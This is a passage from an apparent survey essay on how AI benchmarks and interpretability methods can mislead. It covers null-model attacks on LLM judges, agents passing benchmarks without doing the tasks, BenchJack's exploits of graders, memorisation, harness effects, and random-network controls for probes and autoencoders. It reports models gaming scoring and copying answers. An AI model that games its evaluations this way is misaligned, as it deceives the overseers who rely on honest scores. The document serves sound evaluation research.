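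Zheng and colleagues tried two defences. The first was to keep the judge's exact instructions secret and publish only paraphrases, but a reply optimised on the paraphrases still won 92% of comparisons decided by a smaller judge. The second was to filter out unnatural text, but a filter loose enough to accept all of the reference model's replies also accepted the 76.8% reply.

*Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (xszheng2020, 2024) shows that AlpacaEval's maintainers accepted the null model's results into the project in October 2024. This gave the benchmark a control baseline, a case that takes the same test but is known to lack the property being tested. Arena-Hard-Auto has since moved to version 2.0, which has 750 new prompts and newer judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. The new prompts don't prevent the attack, because the null model's reply ignores them. The newer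 judges might, but finding out would require repeating the attack on them.

### Passing agent benchmarks without doing the tasks

An agent is a model that works in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agent benchmarks usually check the result with an ordinary program, which can't be persuaded but can have other weaknesses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target skill. Outcome validity means that the check passes if and only if the agent completed the task.

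τ-bench, which simulates customer service, failed the first condition. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned nothing also passed these tasks. It scored 38% overall, more than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, without completing any of them. Other errors were smaller. Weak tests inflated scores on KernelBench by 31 percentage points, and faulty text matching inflated those on WebArena by 5.2%.

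In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such flaws. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without doing any of its tasks. The agent must use the official evaluation program and only the information and actions available to a model during a real test. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks and reported 219 flaws in total. In six of the ten, the main flaw was that the agent shared an environment with the grading program or could alter output that the program relied on. In two others, the main flaw was that the agent could access the answers, and in the remaining two it was that the grading program executed text supplied by the agent.

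Repairs helped only some of the benchmarks. A first round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of tasks that could be passed with an exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds, this share was below 10% on those four and zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. A share of zero means only that BenchJack found no more working exploits. The other benchmarks had a basic design problem, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, that a patch could not fix. The quantum score sXES likewise kept its basic weakness despite a new formula.

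AI agents can take shortcuts, as BERT did when it relied on clues in the wording. Wang and colleagues cite several cases. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, whose tasks are real bugs from public software projects, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that two models from 2025, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gamed the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

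### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well because it saw the questions and answers during training. If a model can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised the answers to 30% of a test, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. The score alone doesn't show that the extra 12 points came from memorisation. Certified randomness avoids a similar problem by using new circuits, so that the answers can't be computed in advance.

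People often disagree about how much leakage matters in practice. Critics of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, reported that training on its data could raise a model's score by 112%. The site's operator objected in *Our response* that the critics had measured this gain on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, and not on the site's human votes. If so, the result shows that training on related data can greatly increase a benchmark score, but it doesn't show how much such training has distorted the site's ranking.

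Test designers usually keep questions private so that models cannot rely on memorised answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a policy of reporting top scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks only for question sets that are at least partly private. But a good score on hidden questions predicts only how a model will do on more questions of the same kind. Similarly, a student who has learned to recite definitions will do well on hidden questions that ask for definitions.

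### Potemkin understanding

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues formally defined this last problem in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and call the correct interpretation f\*. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions that reveals whether a person understands the concept, because any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on S agrees with it everywhere. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake. A model has Potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f\* on S but differs from it elsewhere.

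The study used definitions as the keystones, testing whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, their failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly classified those lines as not rhyming.

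Of these three rates, the study doubled only the one for classification, because guessing gets half of those questions right. The plain error rates are therefore about 28% for classification and 40% for each of the other two tasks. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, mistakenly halves all three. Its better objection is that the study had no human baseline. Students often memorise a definition they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) likewise notes that people can know a rule without applying it consistently. The post still suggests that people would probably fail less often than the models did.

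Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered this objection by simulating stricter keystones, which also required several correct classifications. Models that passed them did only slightly better on further questions. In another test, models judged whether their own examples fitted the concept and contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini, so some of the incoherence may be specific to one generation of models.

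Later work suggests that models often have the knowledge but fail to use it. In *CORE* (2025), models that failed a mathematics exercise could usually still state the concept behind it. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible reasons for such gaps: the ability is missing, the model has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or the relevant representation isn't connected to the model's choice of action. Gains from prompting support the second explanation. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), worked examples raised accuracy on one test of reasoning about other people's beliefs from 38.0% to 66.5% for a Qwen model and from 40.9% to 61.5% for a Llama model. But the examples may also have taught the models something new, so the gains don't prove that the models already had the ability.

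### Humanity's First Exam

The Potemkin definition treats a model's interpretation as fixed, but a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a benchmark of 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with, for example, different names or a different layout. More than half of the questions include an image. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

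The team ran each question six times on 18 models, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | One try | Four tries, same question | All 16 tries in a family | At least one of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 100% |
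| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 98.5% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on all 16. This measure is severe. If a model answers three versions perfectly and gets one of six runs wrong on the fourth, the family counts for only a third, although 23 of the 24 answers were right.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they almost always get at least one of the 16 tries right. That evidence is weaker than it seems, since one success on any of the four versions is enough. However, GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2% of the questions wrong almost every time and nearly all the others right every time, which is why it passed 92.4% of the families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. Across all the models, about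 half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and half from inconsistency.

Some variants also seem to be harder for models in a way that people don't notice. The reviewers had checked that all four variants in one spatial family used the same logic, but 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, in 78 of 108 runs altogether. The other three led to only 11 failures in total.

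The benchmark provides some evidence for the assumption behind Potemkin understanding, that models and people go wrong in different ways. Across 19 question types, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects in pictures. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered partly different questions, and the team had selected questions that models got wrong.

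The team kept a question only if at least one of its trial models had failed it, so the results don't give the error rate on everyday tasks. Nobody measured whether people could answer all 16 questions in a family correctly. On the original questions in the final set, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. If their errors were independent, they would answer all 16 correctly only about 21% of the time. The exam is therefore good evidence that models are less reliable than their single-try scores suggest, but not that they are less reliable than people.

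It also estimates how often a familiar shortcut causes a mistake. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. Errors in reading images accounted for 73%. A language model assigned these causes, but a second one chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and finish each level in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, expected AI systems to need many more actions than a person, even if they solved the games.

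GPT-6 Astra proved this wrong, but its score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to the features of OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) reports 70.3% and 100% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

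With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness mattered more than how long the model was allowed to reason. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting, and at least 96.7% on the adapted one at every setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

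The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for relying on the higher score. Other software can have an equally large effect. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Strands' own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. But when a harness only preserves a model's own work, the model still has to discover the rules of a game, so the headline's "not the model" goes too far in Astra's case.

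Hangleiter defended quantum tasks tailored to the device by arguing that the gates stay fixed after calibration, and OpenAI can make a similar argument. It adapted the software, not the games, and the features it used work for any long conversation. The argument would not cover a harness with a solver for these particular games. The standard harness has the separate advantage of running every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize now reports both scores. The claim should therefore name the harness as well as the model. GPT-6.2 Astra can solve these games with its reasoning preserved but does considerably worse with only its own notes.

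The human comparison has conditions too. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games. *VISTA* (2026) reports that ten people tried each game, and the organisers kept it if at least two finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, which is impressive because the baseline leaves out the people who failed.

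### What a spoofer leaves open

If a spoofer can score well on a benchmark, a high score isn't enough to prove that a model has the skill being tested, but any particular model may still have it. On τ-bench, the empty agent got its 38% from the impossible tasks, while the GPT-4o agent may have got much of its 35% from the other tasks. Even IQuest-Coder-V1, which did copy some answers, would still score about 61% with those answers removed.

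Failures need the same caution. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that failing a few tasks that people can do doesn't show that a model lacks a mental ability, because such abilities come in degrees. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon got through 55.1% of the mathematical and algorithmic families without an error when it reasoned only briefly, but 97.5% when it reasoned more. Anyone who had tested it only at the lower setting would have badly underestimated it.

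A developer can support a capability claim by first running an agent that does nothing through the same test and reporting its score. Checking the model's actions can then show whether it did the task, and new questions with varied wording can show whether it relied on memorised answers or a narrow pattern. The strongest evidence comes from problems that nobody had solved before, because no answer could have leaked.

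Current models have supplied much of this evidence for some skills. GPT-6.2 Astra made no errors in 98.3% of the mathematical and algorithmic families in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues keep most of their questions private, and the model came out after they had collected them, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra played games from a set that is not public, and it kept notes on the rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own. Random moves would not have beaten the human baseline for actions. ARC Prize accepts the result as progress towards general skill but not as proof of human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and a machine-checked proof can confirm such a solution without a benchmark.

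The evidence is weaker for visual perception, where even the best models make consistent mistakes on easy questions. It is also weaker for software agents, as long as developers report scores from benchmarks that an agent can pass without doing the work. Reviewing the agents' actions would help, but Wang and colleagues warn that automated detectors often miss this kind of cheating. They recommend isolating the agent from the grader before the test begins.

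## Control tests for interpretability methods

Researchers measured how much of a τ-bench score requires no skill by testing an agent that did nothing. Interpretability researchers can similarly check a claim about a trained network's mechanism by applying their method to an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. If the method finds a concept equally well in both networks, the result is not evidence that the trained network learned the concept.

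*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. Statisticians know how to fix that error, but neural networks pose a harder problem because a random one can beat chance by a wide margin for reasons unrelated to learning.

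An early control test examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or one layer at a time, and compared the maps from before and after. If a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its sensitivity to the two inputs is (w₁, w₂), so an accurate map must change when the weights change. Some maps still looked plausible after the weights were randomized.

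*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the test's outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, two standard methods passed. Their maps picked out the relevant object in trained networks and looked clearly different in random ones. So a method can fail a control test because of the test data.

### Probes and control tasks

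Researchers train a probe on a model's activations for labelled text, for example to predict each word's part of speech, and measure its accuracy on new text. But the probe itself learns from the labels. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, it could memorise that the activations for "walk" go with "verb", without using any information the model encodes about the word's role in the sentence.

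Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019):

1. Assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Walk" might become an adjective.
2. Relabel the whole text accordingly, so that "walk" is an adjective wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same type of probe on the new labels.

The random labels in a control task have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorisation could account for most of its success. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

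Selectivity has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads information out through a prompt. The method scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, which made it look like the least selective of those tested. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. A random label depends only on the word, and activations usually identify the word, so some of that success can come from information already in the model.

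Comparing a trained network with random ones avoids this difficulty. The *Dead Salmons* paper turns the comparison into a significance test. Researchers run the whole analysis on B random networks, count the number k that do at least as well as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p stays below 5% only if at most four of them do as well as the trained network. The paper applied this test to BERT, an older language model, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. A random network still gives each word its own consistent activations, so the average over a review reflects which words the review contains, and words like "terrible" help predict whether it is positive. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the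 random networks.

The other layers may still contain the information. The test measures whether training made a label easier to read, and the input vectors for individual words already contain much of the information about parts of speech.

Recent work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes beat this control,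 by an average of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so position can't explain the difference.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A probe finds only concepts for which researchers already have labels. Sparse autoencoders search for features without labels, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from one. They rely on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a layer represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the activations, and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder approximates the activations x as

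x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where it learns the directions d, and almost all of the strengths z are zero for any one word. Its encoder calculates the strengths, and its decoder adds up the directions. One measure of success is explained variance, the share of the variation in x that this sum reproduces. Another is an automated interpretability score, which is high if a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict where it is active.

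Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies. Among the smallest models, the trained versions scored better on interpretability, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger, and at 6.9 billion weights the scores overlapped. Explained variance was often similar too.

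Heap and colleagues also tried a harsher control that gave a word new random numbers each time it occurred. The interpretability score then fell almost to chance. A score well above chance therefore requires words to have consistent vectors, but it doesn't require the layers above them to have learned anything.

This fits their proposed explanation, which takes one line of algebra. Suppose the input vectors already have a sparse structure, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z contains the few nonzero strengths. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

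Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the strengths are the same, so an autoencoder can find the same features as before. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which sometimes made the output look even sparser in small experiments. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

Defenders of autoencoders can fairly reply that the method is working as intended here, because a random network does carry structure from the text and the autoencoder finds it. But given this result, a high average score can't be treated as evidence of something the network learned.

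Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and instead limited what the autoencoder could learn. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed at theirs, which largely fixed when each feature was active. The table shows results for the Gemma-2-2B model. The probing test measures how well a single feature predicts a concept, and guessing scores 0.50. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

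| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Probing barely distinguishes the trained autoencoder from the random ones, because almost any concept will match some of the 73,728 features. The other two measures distinguish them better, but less well than one might hope.

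Korznikov and colleagues' stronger claim is that their baselines match trained autoencoders. This claim depends mainly on a milder baseline, in which the decoder could learn but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. This baseline scored 0.79 on explained variance, up to 0.78 on editing and 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained version. But the restriction leaves a lot of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that start, whereas a random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to the feature. The baseline's results show that good scores don't require the best directions, which is less alarming than random directions doing equally well.

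There is also direct evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the true features. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

### Measures that change with training

Heap and colleagues found one measure on which trained and random networks differ. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across words and word fragments. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't show this rise.

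Entropy alone is not good evidence that a feature reflects learning, because the harsh control, which used new random numbers for every word, had high entropy throughout. Its features responded to many words for no describable reason. A feature is better evidence of learning if it responds to many words and has a description that predicts where it is active.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer separation with a method that looks for features in the model's own activations, without training an autoencoder. Its detection score, for which chance is 0.50, was considerably higher in trained models:

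| Model | Trained | Random weights | Target features detected with random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

An open-ended search of the random models produced only one candidate feature in 600 attempts, and that feature grouped unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". The random models still scored well above chance, because similar inputs stay similar after random layers. The comparison used one random version of each model, so it doesn't show how much the random scores vary.

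The type of data also matters. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't correspond to anything sparse in the input, so a random network has less existing structure to pass on. Tests on chess-like tasks may therefore detect learning better than tests on ordinary text.

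### Swapping activations

Probes and autoencoders can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the model uses a given piece of information, researchers run the model on two inputs, which *Parasite Features* (2026) calls the source and the base. They copy part of the activations from the source run into the base run and let the computation continue.

Suppose Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should answer "Juana". One possible algorithm uses a variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then returns the other name. If the giver is named first in the source sentence, copying the variable's value from there into the mango sentence should change the answer to "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

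To make the swap, researchers must know where the network stores the variable. They usually learn a map that transforms the activations so that a few of the resulting numbers represent the variable. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, describes a linear version of this method. The map picks out a few directions, and training adjusts these directions, but not the network's weights, until swaps along them give the algorithm's answers.

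The general theory doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The two most important are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer and that, at each layer, every possible answer has some pattern of activations that produces it. Roughly, a complicated enough map can then identify the input from the activations and compute any variable the algorithm needs. After the swap, it can convert the result into activations that produce the required answer.

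In that case, the map contains the algorithm, whether or not the network does. This is shared structure, because the algorithm being tested also supplies the answers used to train the map.

The proof only shows that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also learned one in practice. On the task with two names, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. For the model with 410 million parameters, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

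Flexible maps also changed conclusions about where a network stores information. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps.

### Restricting the map

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again. On the two-name task, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But a linear map may miss information the network stores in another form, while an unrestricted map can find an algorithm the network doesn't implement.

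How much the restriction to linear maps misses is an empirical question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

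Hangleiter's definition of finite-fidelity sampling closed a similar loophole by requiring the device to fix one state before it receives the measurement. Without these restrictions, almost anything could pass.

The quantum condition restricts the order of steps, however, while linearity restricts the form of the map. Researchers still fit a linear map to the same kind of swaps they will test it on. A closer counterpart to the quantum condition would be to learn the map on some names, freeze it, and then test it on others. When Sutter and colleagues did this, their flexible map failed on the new names, although it had passed the ordinary test, which used new examples with familiar names.

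The quantum condition also has firmer support. Physicists have good reason to think that a device's state doesn't depend on a measurement nobody has chosen yet. No comparable theory implies that neural networks must store information linearly, so testing a fixed map on new kinds of input seems the better of the two safeguards.

### Two circuits for one behaviour

Several explanations can pass even a strict test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that studying features one at a time doesn't explain how they interact, which is why researchers look for circuits. Researchers often test a circuit by removing everything else from the network and checking whether the output stays the same.

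A small network shows how this can go wrong. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. The network returns 1 if "a or b" − "a and b" + "only a" + "only b" is above 0.5. Each of the four terms is the output of an inner neuron, which is 1 if the quoted condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | a or b | a and b | only a | only b | Total | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
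| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the "a or b" and "a and b" neurons gives totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so every output is still right. This circuit checks that at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Keeping only the "only a" and "only b" neurons gives the same totals, but this circuit detects each of the two acceptable cases separately. The two circuits share no neurons, and we can't choose between them on simplicity, because each has two neurons and fails if either is removed.

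Swapping one activation shows that both circuits are incomplete. When the network runs on a = 0, b = 1 with the value of "a and b" copied from a run on a = 1, b = 1, the or-and circuit predicts 1 − 1 = 0. But the full network's total is 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 1, so its output stays at 1. If "only b" is instead copied from a run on a = 0, b = 0, the other circuit predicts 0, but the network again returns 1. The network runs both methods at once, so its output can stay the same when one of them is disrupted.

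Trained networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inner layers of three neurons to compute XOR and checked every possible circuit. They found 85 that always gave the right output, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They didn't require these circuits to be minimal, so some may differ only by a connection that does nothing. But activation swapping didn't identify a single explanation either, because both algorithms the team tested achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the team found 159 ways to place them in the network.

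When the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. These networks are tiny, and language models learn far more than four tasks, so the counts are weak evidence of how many interpretations a language model would allow.

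### How stable circuits are in language models

Because nobody can list every circuit in a language model, researchers score each connection by how much swapping the value it carries changes the output, average the scores over many examples, and keep the connections with the highest scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the examples and settings, using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2.

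Their main measure was the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit using each. The average overlap was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 when they generated new examples or paraphrased the prompts.

Settings could matter even more. In one task, the model had to complete a range of years with a later year. For a Llama model, one choice of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10. Their outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of examples, but the circuits had an overlap of only 0.086, or three shared connections. A researcher who had run only one of these searches would have seen no sign of the other circuit.

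Some of this instability comes from poor methods, and better ones may reduce it. The usual shortcut for scoring connections is noisier than the exact calculation. Many of the circuits were also bad explanations. On the two-name task, circuits found in the same Llama model gave a different answer from the model on about 70% of examples or more. Unstable circuits therefore don't prove that a model has several equally good explanations. The team suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resampled datasets is above 0.8, and describes this threshold as tentative.

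### Predicting new interventions

Some researchers think a unique explanation is unnecessary. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recounts a dispute in which critics argued that swapping activations can switch on a pathway the model doesn't normally use, in which case a successful swap misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied in part that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

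That is a reasonable standard for someone who only wants to steer a model. It is less satisfactory for claiming that a model understands something because it uses the right mechanism, since two explanations can match on every tested case but differ on new ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, argues that an interpretability claim should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that.

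*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examined 50 small networks on a task that depends on whether handwritten digits are at least 5. In some training sets, the amount of ink always matched whether the digit was at least 5, so a network could learn to judge the ink instead of the digit. Measuring accuracy on more images of the same kind can't show which of the two a network learned.

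The proposed method starts with a list of candidate explanations, swaps activations inside the network, and discards candidates that predict the results incorrectly. It stops when all the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every intervention that changes at most R variables, though they may still describe different mechanisms. In the XOR example, the two circuits make the same predictions when R is 0 but not when R is 1.

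The researchers could check this guarantee because each network had a narrow layer of binary values, which let them run every permitted intervention. A language model has far too many possible interventions for that. The autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, which form about 2.7 billion pairs. Researchers can test only a sample of these, and explanations that match on the sample may differ elsewhere.

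## Language models as judges and explainers of other models

Reading examples for each of 73,728 features would take people too long, so researchers often use one language model to explain or grade another. The verifier shares much of its training data with the model it checks, and sometimes starts from the same weights, so both may make the same mistake.

### Automated feature description

To describe a feature automatically, researchers usually follow these steps:

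1. Show a language model, the describer, passages in which the feature is strongly active, and mark the words where this happens.
2. Have the describer write a short label, such as "mentions of bridges".
3. Give another model, the predictor, the label and some new passages, and have it predict where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity. The closer the match, the higher the score.

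The real activity comes from the network, not from either model's opinion, so an unrelated label gets a low score. But the score also depends on the passages in step 3, and a test without near misses can't distinguish a precise label from one that is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge. If the test has five passages about that bridge and five about cooking, the labels "mentions of bridges" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" both score 10 out of 10. Adding five passages about other bridges lowers the first label's score to 10 out of 15, while the second scores 15 out of 15.

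The describer and predictor may also read a label in the same unusual way. If both apply "formal tone" only to legal documents, the label can score well for a feature that responds to legal documents, but it will mislead a person. Having people make some of the predictions would expose this. The score also doesn't measure how the feature affects the output. Nor does a high score show that the network learned the feature, since features from random networks can score well too.

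### Translating activations into sentences

Other methods describe what a model represents while it processes a particular text. Researchers run the model under study, the subject, on the text and insert some of its activations into a second model, the describer. They then ask the describer a question, such as which currency a country uses. The describer is often a copy of the subject, because describers have difficulty interpreting activations from a different model.

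The describer can answer correctly without revealing anything about the subject's knowledge. If the activations preserve the words "United States", the describer can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much of two such methods' success could come from the describer's own knowledge. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a describer, which needs no extra training if it is a copy of the subject. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the describer to answer questions about all the activations in a layer.

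On six kinds of factual question, a Llama model using LIT averaged 0.64 and one using Patchscopes averaged 0.38. The same Llama model also scored 0.64 when given the text instead of activations. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and an ordinary Llama model answering from these imperfect reconstructions also averaged 0.64. The benchmark therefore can't show that LIT does more than reconstruct the text, although these results don't prove that it works this way.

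A better test needs facts that only the subject has learned. The team trained subjects on biographies of invented people and asked describers about six attributes, such as country and favourite food. The table shows average accuracy for Llama.

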